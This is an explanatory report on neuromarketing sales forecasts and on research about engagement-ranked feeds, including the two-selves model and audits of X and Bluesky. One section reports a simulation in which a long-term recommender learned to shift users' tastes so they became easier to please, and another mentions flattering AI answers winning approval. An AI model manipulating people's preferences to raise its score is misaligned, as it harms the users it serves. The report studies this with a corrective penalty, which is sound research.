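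It is harder to say why the scans worked. In the 2021 models, products that produced more activity in the ventral striatum when people first saw them sold less well. Earlier studies of songs and advertisements had found the opposite. Once the price appeared, more activity there went with higher sales, as expected. Activity in the anterior insula also went with higher sales, although in studies of small loans and crowdfunding it had gone with failure. The researchers note both discrepancies. On INSEAD Knowledge, they suggest that scans capture an immediate emotional response that people lose when they put it into words. That may be right, but the first ventral striatum result doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation, in which a product sells because people feel a pleasant rush on first seeing it.

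The researchers also made their forecasts after the sales had happened. They scanned people between June and August 2018, but the weeks forecast in the 2021 version had ended that January. Only 5% of survey respondents had bought the newer products, so personal experience probably didn't drive the results. But participants could have seen the products in shops or advertisements, and they would be more likely to have seen the popular ones. A retailer would want evidence that the method works on products nobody has seen yet.

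### What a better forecast is worth

The researchers, writing on INSEAD Knowledge, put the cost of a survey covering 50 products at roughly €15,000 and a comparable fMRI study at around €30,000. They estimate that scans alone could save the chain about €56,000 a year by reducing unsold stock and missed sales. Scans and a survey together could save about €225,000, with the data costing €50,000. On these figures, a company that had already paid for scans would save another €169,000 by spending €20,000 more on a survey.

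The 2021 version shows how the researchers first calculated savings:

saving = reduction in error × weekly sales at cost × holding cost × weeks until the retailer corrects its orders

For the scans, the saving was 0.24 × €141,518 × 0.20 × 4, or about €27,000. If the retailer took eight weeks to notice its mistake, the saving doubled.

The weak point is the 20% holding cost. Companies usually quote this cost per year, but the formula charges all of it on each week's surplus, which would make sense only if surplus lemonade were stored for a year. If it sold within a month, the holding cost would be a twelfth as large, and the four-week saving would fall to about €2,300, far less than the price of the scans. Spoiled food and empty shelves would raise the saving. The 2026 estimate covers write-downs and missed sales, so it may be sounder, but a retailer should redo the calculation with its own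 costs before buying scans.

### Forty-four answers against 1,451

The 44 people in the scanner also filled in the customer survey. Their answers predicted sales as well as those of the 1,451 customers, even though the researchers had chosen the larger group to resemble the chain's shoppers. This is surprising given the crowdfunding experiment, where participants' choices predicted the crowd's behavior less well as the crowd became less like them.

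A few dozen people are enough to average out most individual quirks, so the larger group could do much better only if it were more typical of shoppers. Even that would matter only if students and shoppers ranked the products differently, since liking everything a little less wouldn't change the ranking. In the online panels that Genevsky and colleagues used, people who were demographically less similar to the participants made less similar choices. But age and education may affect choices of tinned tuna less than choices of documentary films.

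The type of question may matter more. Genevsky and colleagues used people's own choices, while the best survey question in the German study was about other people's choices. A student who would never buy an expensive liqueur can still guess that many shoppers will. This is the most likely explanation for stocking decisions, since managers are also guessing what shoppers will buy.

The tie on sales may mean very little. In the 2021 version, the survey of 1,451 customers barely improved on the baseline, and if neither group's answers contain much information about sales, neither will forecast better than the other. A modest difference is also hard to detect with only 56 products. The researchers could learn more by comparing the two groups one question at a time. If a representative sample is useful because of its members' tastes, the 1,451 should do better on "would you buy this?" and no better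 on "would others buy this?"

### Electrodes, gaze, sweat and faces

Most companies will never use a scanner. *A gateway to consumers' minds* (Hakim and Levy) puts the price of one at $1 million to $2 million, plus $500 to $1,000 per participant. An advanced EEG device costs about $50,000 and is cheap to run.

EEG analysts often measure the strength of brain rhythms. Alpha waves, at 8 to 12 cycles per second, weaken when something new catches a person's attention, while the faster beta waves tend to be stronger during active visual attention. Some analysts compare alpha waves over the left and right sides of the forehead, on the theory that the difference shows whether a feeling is positive or negative. Others measure the brain's response just after a picture appears. One part of this response, the late positive potential, reflects how the viewer evaluates the picture emotionally.

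Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, but a person may stare at a label because it is attractive or because the print is too small. Heart rate and skin conductance show arousal but not whether it is pleasant. Facial coding classifies expressions such as disgust or anger, so it depends on people showing what they feel.

Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues (2022) examined 174 papers in *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures*. They judged the left–right difference in alpha waves and the late positive potential to be the most reliable signs of preference, but results for both were mixed. One of their main criteria was how consistently a measure matched the preferences people reported. That is a reasonable way to find out what an EEG signal means, but it can't show that EEG improves on a questionnaire, because an EEG measure that matched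 people's answers perfectly would give the company the same information at a higher cost.

Hakim and Levy urge researchers to show what neural measures add to ordinary ones. They note that questionnaires alone can explain much of what consumers choose, and cite a 2015 study of television advertisements by Venkatraman and colleagues, one of the broadest comparisons so far. As Varga and colleagues summarise the study, its outcome was the advertising elasticity of 37 advertisements, which is how strongly sales respond to spending on them. The team started with a survey of 186 people, then tested what other measures could add: a reaction-time test of implicit attitudes (80 people), eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance (29 people), and fMRI (33 people). Greater activity in the ventral striatum was associated with higher elasticity. The scans therefore contained relevant information, but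 so did the questionnaires, which cost far less.

Digital advertisements are easier to study because a company can record what each visitor does. In *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements*, Kislov, Gorin and colleagues (2022) used ten banners from a food retailer's campaign, which 291,301 internet users had seen. They recorded EEG and eye movements from 25 people and asked 48 others whether they liked each banner. The outcome was how long users stayed on the retailer's website after clicking.

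The ratio of beta to alpha waves, a measure of attention, correlated at 0.73 with time on the website. Looking time for the product picture correlated at 0.54 and stated liking at 0.41, neither statistically significant. But with ten banners, a correlation of 0.41 is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.8, so liking may predict time on the website as well as the brain-wave ratio does. The researchers tested six measures, and even if none were related to time on the website, there would be roughly a 9% chance of at least one correlation as strong as 0.73. The left–right difference in alpha waves, one of the two best measures in the review by Byrne and colleagues, correlated at only −0.16.

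A model combining EEG with eye tracking explained 79% of the differences between banners, after adjusting for the number of variables, compared with 9% for liking. But the model used five measurements to explain ten banners, and Kislov and colleagues did not test it on new ones. It was the best of their four models on the Akaike information criterion, but it becomes the worst with the standard correction for small samples. They also left liking out of the combined model, so their results don't show whether body measures add anything to a survey.

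### The 97% claim about hit songs

In *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023) reported using heart data to tell hit songs from flops with 97% accuracy. They fitted 33 people with heart sensors and played them 24 recent songs. A streaming service had chosen the songs, 13 hits with over 700,000 streams and 11 flops. Commercial software converted the heart data into a score for "immersion", a supposed blend of attention and emotion. According to Scientific American, Zak co-founded the company behind the software, and the paper does not explain how the conversion works.

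Among songs that listeners didn't already know, hits and flops got practically the same ratings, at 4.49 and 4.48 out of 10. Hits scored slightly higher on immersion, at 4.17 against 4.10. A simple statistical model based on two immersion measures correctly identified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops, or about 16 of the 24 songs, compared with the 13 it would have got right by calling every song a hit. Immersion also had almost no correlation with the number of streams (0.03), which is surprising if it measures what makes songs popular.

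The 97% figure comes from tests on synthetic songs. Because 24 songs are too few for machine learning, Merritt and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic ones with the same statistical properties, roughly 400 for every real song. They trained a model on half of these and tested it on the other half. The model gave almost all its weight to a method that labels each song by finding the three most similar songs in the training data. A synthetic song in the test half probably had very similar songs in the training half, already correctly labeled.

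Researchers at Princeton University called the results "bogus" for this reason. They identified the error as data leakage, which means testing a model on data identical or very similar to its training data. They compared it to giving students the answers before an exam.

Merritt and colleagues also report that their model correctly labelled 23 of the 24 real songs. But they had generated the training data from those same songs, so this wasn't an independent test either. Their check for overfitting has the same flaw. When they used only the first minute of each song, the model's accuracy on the real songs was 66%, the same as the simple model's. They acknowledge that they had no other songs to test it on and that the model "might have overfitted the data."

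To test the claim properly, the researchers would have to set some songs aside before generating any synthetic data. They could also use unreleased songs. All 24 songs were already hits or flops when people heard them, so the study tested whether success could be recognised after the fact rather than forecast.

### Matching the measure to the decision

A retailer that wants to know which products its managers will stock should ask people what others would buy. A few dozen respondents may be enough, though the German study is weak evidence for that. To predict sales of familiar products, the retailer should start with price and promotion records because it already has them. Scans look most promising for an unusual product with no sales history. Reducing error by about a fifth could matter for an expensive launch, but so far that result comes from one chain, and the method has not been tried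 before a launch.

The evidence for cheaper sensors is weaker. Varga and colleagues note that most neuromarketing companies use EEG to adjust advertisements, for example by shortening them, rather than to forecast sales. EEG's precise timing could help an editor see where viewers lose interest. Online advertisers can often skip the laboratory. The food retailer in the banner study measured the effect on behavior directly by showing its ten banners at random to real users and recording what they did.

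Grocery sales are also slightly better evidence of considered preferences than Kickstarter pledges. The German researchers forecast a product's second-year sales, when many buyers would have tasted it and bought it again. But the 56 products included soft drinks and alcohol, which people may keep buying while trying to cut down.

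## Formal models of users whose impulses and goals differ

Neuroscientists have separated wanting a reward from enjoying it, first in rats and later in people. Computer scientists have modelled what happens when a platform learns from behaviour that may reflect only wanting.

### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure, and many still described it that way into the 2000s. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls believing this too, until his own experiments contradicted it. He judged pleasure by facial expressions. Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and rats do much the same. If dopamine caused pleasure, rats given drugs that block it should have shown less enjoyment of sugar, but their expressions did not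 change.

In a more drastic experiment, researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. Robinson and Berridge (2024) report in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that these rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. They still showed normal pleasure when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eager to eat but didn't make them enjoy the food more.

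Berridge calls the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and uses quotation marks because both can occur without conscious feeling. He also distinguishes "wanting" from ordinary conscious desire, such as a plan to get fit. Human studies broadly support the distinction between "wanting" and "liking". Lowering people's dopamine reduces how much they say they want food or drugs, but not how much they say they like them. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop. Berridge writes that these patients don't seem to get more pleasure from what they pursue.

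In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. One gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often. An observer relying on revealed preference would conclude that they preferred cocaine, although they reported no pleasure from it and did not know they were choosing it more often.

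People can also enjoy something without endorsing it. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. Even a perfect measure of enjoyment would not have shown whether they endorsed their drinking.

The nucleus accumbens is one of the main targets of the dopamine system, so the activity that forecast Kickstarter pledges may have reflected "wanting". The scans did not measure dopamine, though, so they can't confirm this.

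Wanting and liking separate most strikingly in cases involving brain damage, drugs or addiction. In everyday life, they should generally rise and fall together, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes. Some researchers also doubt that the two are as separate as Berridge suggests. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* proposes that the brain specifies each reward once, and that this specification produces both the effort to get the reward and the emotion on receiving it. So a click is probably some evidence of enjoyment, but it is least reliable when the urge to click is unusually strong.

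### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a guest who finishes a bowl of crisps at a party. The well-meaning host assumes the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest eats those too and goes home wishing they had eaten fewer. The paper models a company that makes the same mistake with its platform. The company wants users to be happy but can see only how long they stay, so the problem would remain even if it had no interest in advertising revenue.

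The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. Three numbers describe the feed:

- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more. The higher it is, the longer the user's real interest lasts.
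- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while that interest lasts.

A fourth number, W, is what the user could have gained by spending the time on something else.

A session has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W after subtracting the value of the lost time. In the second, the deliberate self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives expected engagement, E[T], and expected utility, E[S]:

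E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second sum is negative, the deliberate self expects to lose by visiting and stays away, so both engagement and utility are zero.

Take a feed with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. If the platform makes the feed more moreish and changes nothing else, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Net value to the user |
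|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. As moreishness increases, a platform that tracked only session lengths would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit.

The platform could also have reached 15 items by making the content interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q raised to about 0.933, the user would watch 15 items and gain 30. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to determine whether its users are gaining 30 or nothing.

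### Two feeds compared

Imagine a platform choosing between two feeds when the user's time is worth 0.3 per item elsewhere. Feed A holds the user for 40 items worth 0.1 each on average, and feed B for 10 items worth 0.8 each. Their net values are:

Feed A: 40 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −8

Feed B: 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = +5

A platform that maximises engagement chooses feed A because its engagement is 40 rather than 10, even though the user would have been better off doing something else. In the two-selves model, feed A could consist of five items the user wants, worth 0.8 each, followed by 35 worthless items that keep the user scrolling.

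If the deliberate self decides whether to open the feed, it stays away from feed A because it expects to lose 8 there. A's engagement falls from 40 items to zero, so feed B now has higher engagement as well as higher value.

But the option to stay away protects the user only from an expected loss. Suppose the platform finds feed C, which has the same five good items as A but only eight worthless ones after them. Its net value is 5 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.3 = +0.1, so the user opens it. They stay for 13 items, three more than with B, so the platform chooses C. The user gains only 0.1 when they could have gained 5.

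Even this protection depends on the user's foresight. If they expect feed A to hold them for only seven worthless items, they predict a gain of 0.4, open it and lose 8. Some evidence suggests that people misjudge themselves in this way. In *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. When people could limit their future screen time, their use fell substantially. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, and they found that people are partly unaware of these problems. The 31% depends on their economic model, but the demand for limits is harder to explain if people always use their phones as much as they want to.

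The deliberate self may also get no chance to refuse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a user who has not decided to visit the platform but comes across one of its videos embedded in another site.

### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement nearly maximises utility when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. In that case, people stay longer mainly because they are still interested. If the host had refilled a bowl of salad, for example, the guest would probably have been pleased.

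The proof also limits how much the user can lose. If p never exceeds a, and v always stays within b of some typical value v₀, the loss is at most:

2b × (items viewed on the best feed) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

If the best feed lasts five items and is worth 10 to the user, then with v₀ = 3, a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the loss is at most about 1.2. If moreishness can reach 0.9, the limit on the loss rises to about 29, which is more than the feed was worth, so the guarantee is useless.

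When engagement and utility favour different feeds, the more engaging feed must be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen even when the user isn't acting on impulse. Someone who needs to fix a tap might learn how from one short video, or watch a long series because each part contains something useful. They would choose every part of the series deliberately, but would still have preferred the short video.

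Making content more moreish can benefit users, because more gripping videos may also be better. In the first example, suppose v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's gain then rises from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, before falling to zero at about p = 0.94. A platform that stopped at 0.55 would have served its users well, but engagement keeps rising past that point, so the platform couldn't tell from engagement that it should stop.

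Showing more options also makes it more likely that one of them will catch the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one on a screen of five will. But more options give the deliberate self better videos to choose from. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a platform maximising engagement tends to show more options than are best for the user, although they construct a case where it shows fewer.

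### Recommending around temptation

If clicks overstate the value of tempting items, a platform could instead recommend whatever users value most. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation* why this can fail. One of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. That author eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

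In their model, every item has a value to the user, which they call enrichment, and a separate immediate appeal, which they call temptation. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and the options include things outside the platform. Take a user who puts 40% of the weight on enrichment and 60% on temptation:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
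| Serious documentary | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Good comedy | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user leaves to scroll and gets 1 unit of enrichment. If it recommends the comedy, the user watches it and gets 5 units. If the user is a student who should be revising, it may be best for the platform to recommend nothing.

To use this method, a platform has to estimate both quantities. Anwar and colleagues do so by comparing people's choices with their ratings, assuming that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do. Their method beat recommenders that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on data from the film-rating site MovieLens. The assumption is plausible for a film someone rates after watching it, but less so for a thumbs-up that someone gives an AI assistant within seconds of reading a flattering answer.

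Users could also try to train the platform themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate self decides whether to start an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to continue. For example, someone might want calm music for work but tend to get absorbed in a favourite singer. If calm music holds them for 5 minutes and the singer for 20, the platform gets more listening time by recommending the singer unless the user refuses the singer more than three-quarters of the time. With each refusal, the user gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

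Shirali finds that only users who look far enough ahead will think this worthwhile, and the rest will end up serving the algorithm's aim instead of their own. A button that takes a little effort and gives no direct benefit makes it easier to steer the recommendations, because users can signal that they dislike an item without refusing it. The result assumes that the algorithm already understands users' strategies, so a real user might have to refuse the singer for much longer before the recommendations changed.

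### Systems that change what users want

The models so far assume that users' tastes are fixed, and in that case it can help if a platform looks ahead. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) models a platform that learns individual tastes from choices. Maximising engagement can greatly reduce the value users get, but a patient platform that takes their utility into account can come close to the best result for both engagement and utility. It does this partly by recommending risky items alongside popular ones, to discover what each person might love.

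If a feed can change users' tastes, however, a system that looks ahead can also raise engagement by making users easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their artificial users' tastes could move around a circle and all started near the same point. At each step, a user saw a set of items, chose one and adjusted their tastes, balancing what they currently liked against what they expected the feed to offer. Someone who kept seeing one kind of item would therefore gradually come to prefer it.

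The users also chose more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others. The chance of choosing an item was proportional to e^(β × value), multiplied by how common the item was in the set. The higher β is, the more reliably a user picks what they like best. If two items are equally common, and one is worth 1 to the user and the other 0, the user picks the better item 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 4. The average value of the chosen item, which the simulation counts as engagement, rises from 0.73 to 0.98 although the items are the same. A system that can move users towards the predictable part of the circle can therefore increase engagement without finding better content.

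Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise the value of the next choice and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They also trained a version of the second with a penalty for moving users away from two reference points. One was the users' initial tastes. The other was the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. They then scored the chosen items by each set of tastes:

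| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender raised engagement by 31% over the short-term one, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. Nobody had programmed it to change what people wanted, but training favoured whatever increased later engagement. The short-term recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system that optimises only for the short term can still be harmful.

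The penalty largely prevented the shift, but engagement was about 30% lower than without it. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past interactions, which matters because a real platform can't observe tastes directly.

The researchers built the simulation so that a recommender could gain by changing people's tastes. It shows what a recommender may learn to do when it has that opportunity, but not how often the opportunity arises in real feeds. A random feed is also a questionable standard for how tastes change naturally. If someone discovers gardening through a good recommendation, their tastes have departed from that standard, but they may be happy with the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*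 (2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each one either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is too cautious.

### Telling the harmless case from the harmful one

Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate p, q or v for any real feed. Their model assumes that items are independent, that content doesn't adapt during a session and that the deliberate self can accurately judge whether a visit will be worthwhile. It also treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's true ones, a moral judgement that usage data can't confirm. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. That may be true of many feeds, but the size of the problem depends on the content and has to be measured.

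A platform could start by asking people how long they want to spend on it and comparing their answers with how long they stay. In the model, the average difference, measured in items, is p/(1 − p). If users want to watch five items and watch 14, the difference is nine, so p is 0.9. The estimate leaves out people who have already quit the platform, who may have had the strongest reasons to leave.

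The platform could also survey users after sessions of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction among long sessions rises with length if interest usually outlasts impulse (q greater than p) and falls if impulse usually outlasts interest. But real users differ in other ways, and lonely people, for example, may both scroll for longer and feel worse. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement lower satisfaction. If the platform makes those changes for randomly chosen users, differences between people are much less likely to explain the result.

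Breaks can help show whether people are watching on impulse, without asking them. A pause gives the deliberate self a chance to take over. If viewers of science videos continue after a pause but viewers of celebrity gossip leave, the gossip viewers had probably kept watching after they had had enough. Autoplay removes pauses, so it should lengthen gossip sessions more than science ones.

The number of visitors also matters. If a change lengthens the average session but fewer people come back, the feed may have become more moreish and less valuable. Anyone who looked only at the average session among the remaining users would mistake this for an improvement.

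When users leave, it can also look as if tastes have changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Its average reader becomes more extreme even if nobody changes their mind. To find out whether a feed changes what people want, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different versions and track all of them, including those who stop using it.

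## Audits and experiments on engagement-ranked feeds

In the two-selves model, ranking by engagement can serve users badly. To find out whether it does so on real platforms, researchers usually compare the algorithm's feed with a chronological feed, which lists the latest posts from accounts a person follows. People choose those accounts, so a chronological feed already reflects some of their wishes. Researchers can also ask people about each post to find out whether the algorithm's selection suits them better.

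### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the engagement-ranked feed on Twitter, now called X, with a chronological one in February 2023. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and, for each one, said which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

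The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 means that a random political tweet from the algorithm is angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time. A difference of −0.18 means that readers would prefer the algorithm's tweet about 45% of the time. So the algorithm made political tweets considerably angrier but only slightly less welcome. Its political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

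Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. They liked its political tweets less, so they presumably liked its other tweets, such as jokes or sports news, more. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Engagement and stated preference therefore seem to conflict for political tweets, but the time figures cover the whole feed, so they don't establish that politics kept people there.

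Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results barely changed when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets in place of the readers. But participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They may also have felt they should disown outrage when a researcher asked. Twitter's algorithm also included tweets from accounts that participants didn't follow, so some low ratings may reflect unfamiliarity with the authors.

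The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it first showed them. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such effects last. The experiment randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and made political opinions more conservative. *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) reports that the experiment had nearly 5,000 participants and that moving to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. If people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, switching it off will not restore their old feed, and an audit that uses the chronological feed as its baseline will understate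 the algorithm's influence.

### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from their survey, in which each participant had rated about 20 different tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility between parties than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

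Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw fewer tweets hostile to their own side, but about as many hostile to the other side. The new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either party compared with the engagement feed.

Earlier research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, whereas some other biases are automatic. Ranking by what people say they prefer can correct a bias only if they do not want to have it.

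This part of the audit was exploratory. The drop in anger is partly a product of the method, because the same person reported, in one sitting, how angry a tweet made them and whether they wanted more like it. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. People might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had included any.

The researchers then tried breaking ties between tweets in favor of those without hostility towards the other party. With only three possible scores, ties were common, and the change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But the preference for civility came from the researchers, since users who wanted the hostile and civil tweets equally would have had no reason to ask for it.

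### Stated values and amplified values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines how X's feed relates to users' values, which are broader than a wish to see a particular tweet. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X completed a standard inventory of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in posts. To avoid the problem of unfamiliar authors, the researchers looked only at accounts each participant followed, and asked which of those accounts' posts the algorithm was more likely to place in the "For You" feed.

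For each participant, the researchers compared the order of the person's values with the order of the values in the posts. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30 on average, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values the algorithm amplified scored −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a preregistered repeat of the study, Democrats scored −0.20 and Republicans 0.04.

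The algorithm was most likely to amplify posts that expressed obedience to rules, societal security or tradition, and it demoted posts about caring and dependability. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that ranking by engagement promotes some values over others even though nobody has chosen which ones to promote.

Epstein and colleagues describe a single amplification figure for each value, which they compared with each person's list. On that description, the score of −0.15 means that the feed generally runs against the values the typical participant professes, but not necessarily that the algorithm has learned what any particular person dislikes. A person's values also don't determine what they want to read. Someone who cares deeply about their family may still open X for arguments about tax.

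### Replies

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours. They scored the values in posts that people acted on in the same way:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies bore little relation to those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that maximum, if every other interaction counted the same as a like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total (6.8 × 27 = 184 points out of every 277). Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which a user replies angrily to a post, and the algorithm predicts more replies to similar posts and shows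 the user more of those posts.

The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled interactions from 149 people, so 6.8% is about 65 replies, and a few people who argue often could have produced the difference between parties. The researchers say the mechanism needs a causal test. Likes and reposts made up over 90% of interactions and mostly matched people's values, so Stanford's AI institute, HAI, overstates the result in its article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) when it says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

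The difference between parties may have a second cause. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 audit of X with 1,120 artificial accounts. Left-leaning accounts got 80% more toxic content in the "For You" feed than in the feed of accounts they followed, while right-leaning accounts got about the same amount in both. The algorithm amplified right-leaning content for both groups. If X promotes right-leaning posts to everyone, Democrats will get a worse match even if they never reply to anything.

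X has since changed how it uses replies, according to its former head of product, Nikita Bier. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his response to the study, in which he confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and called the reply predictor "the largest contributor" to users seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). The month before he responded, X had multiplied the predictor by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

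Bier gave no data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the change makes sense, because a reply to a friend's holiday photo is more likely to be friendly than a reply to a politician the user despises. X kept the signal and gave it more weight where it was more likely to mean the user wanted to see such posts.

### Experiments with redesigned feeds

An audit describes a feed at one moment and can't show how people would respond to a different one. Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, made a longer test possible. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment led by William Brady with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each person used one of three feeds, assigned at random. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one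 showed them in chronological order, and one was designed to reduce the influence of extreme users.

The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. The redesigned feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

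It is less clear which part of the redesign helped. The feed in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* also filtered out toxic posts and promoted constructive dialogue, which may account for much of the result. Those are decisions about content, although Brady said in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* that the researchers were not making any "top-down decision about content itself" and had only evened out the influence of different users. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the balance of posts there may differ from that on other platforms.

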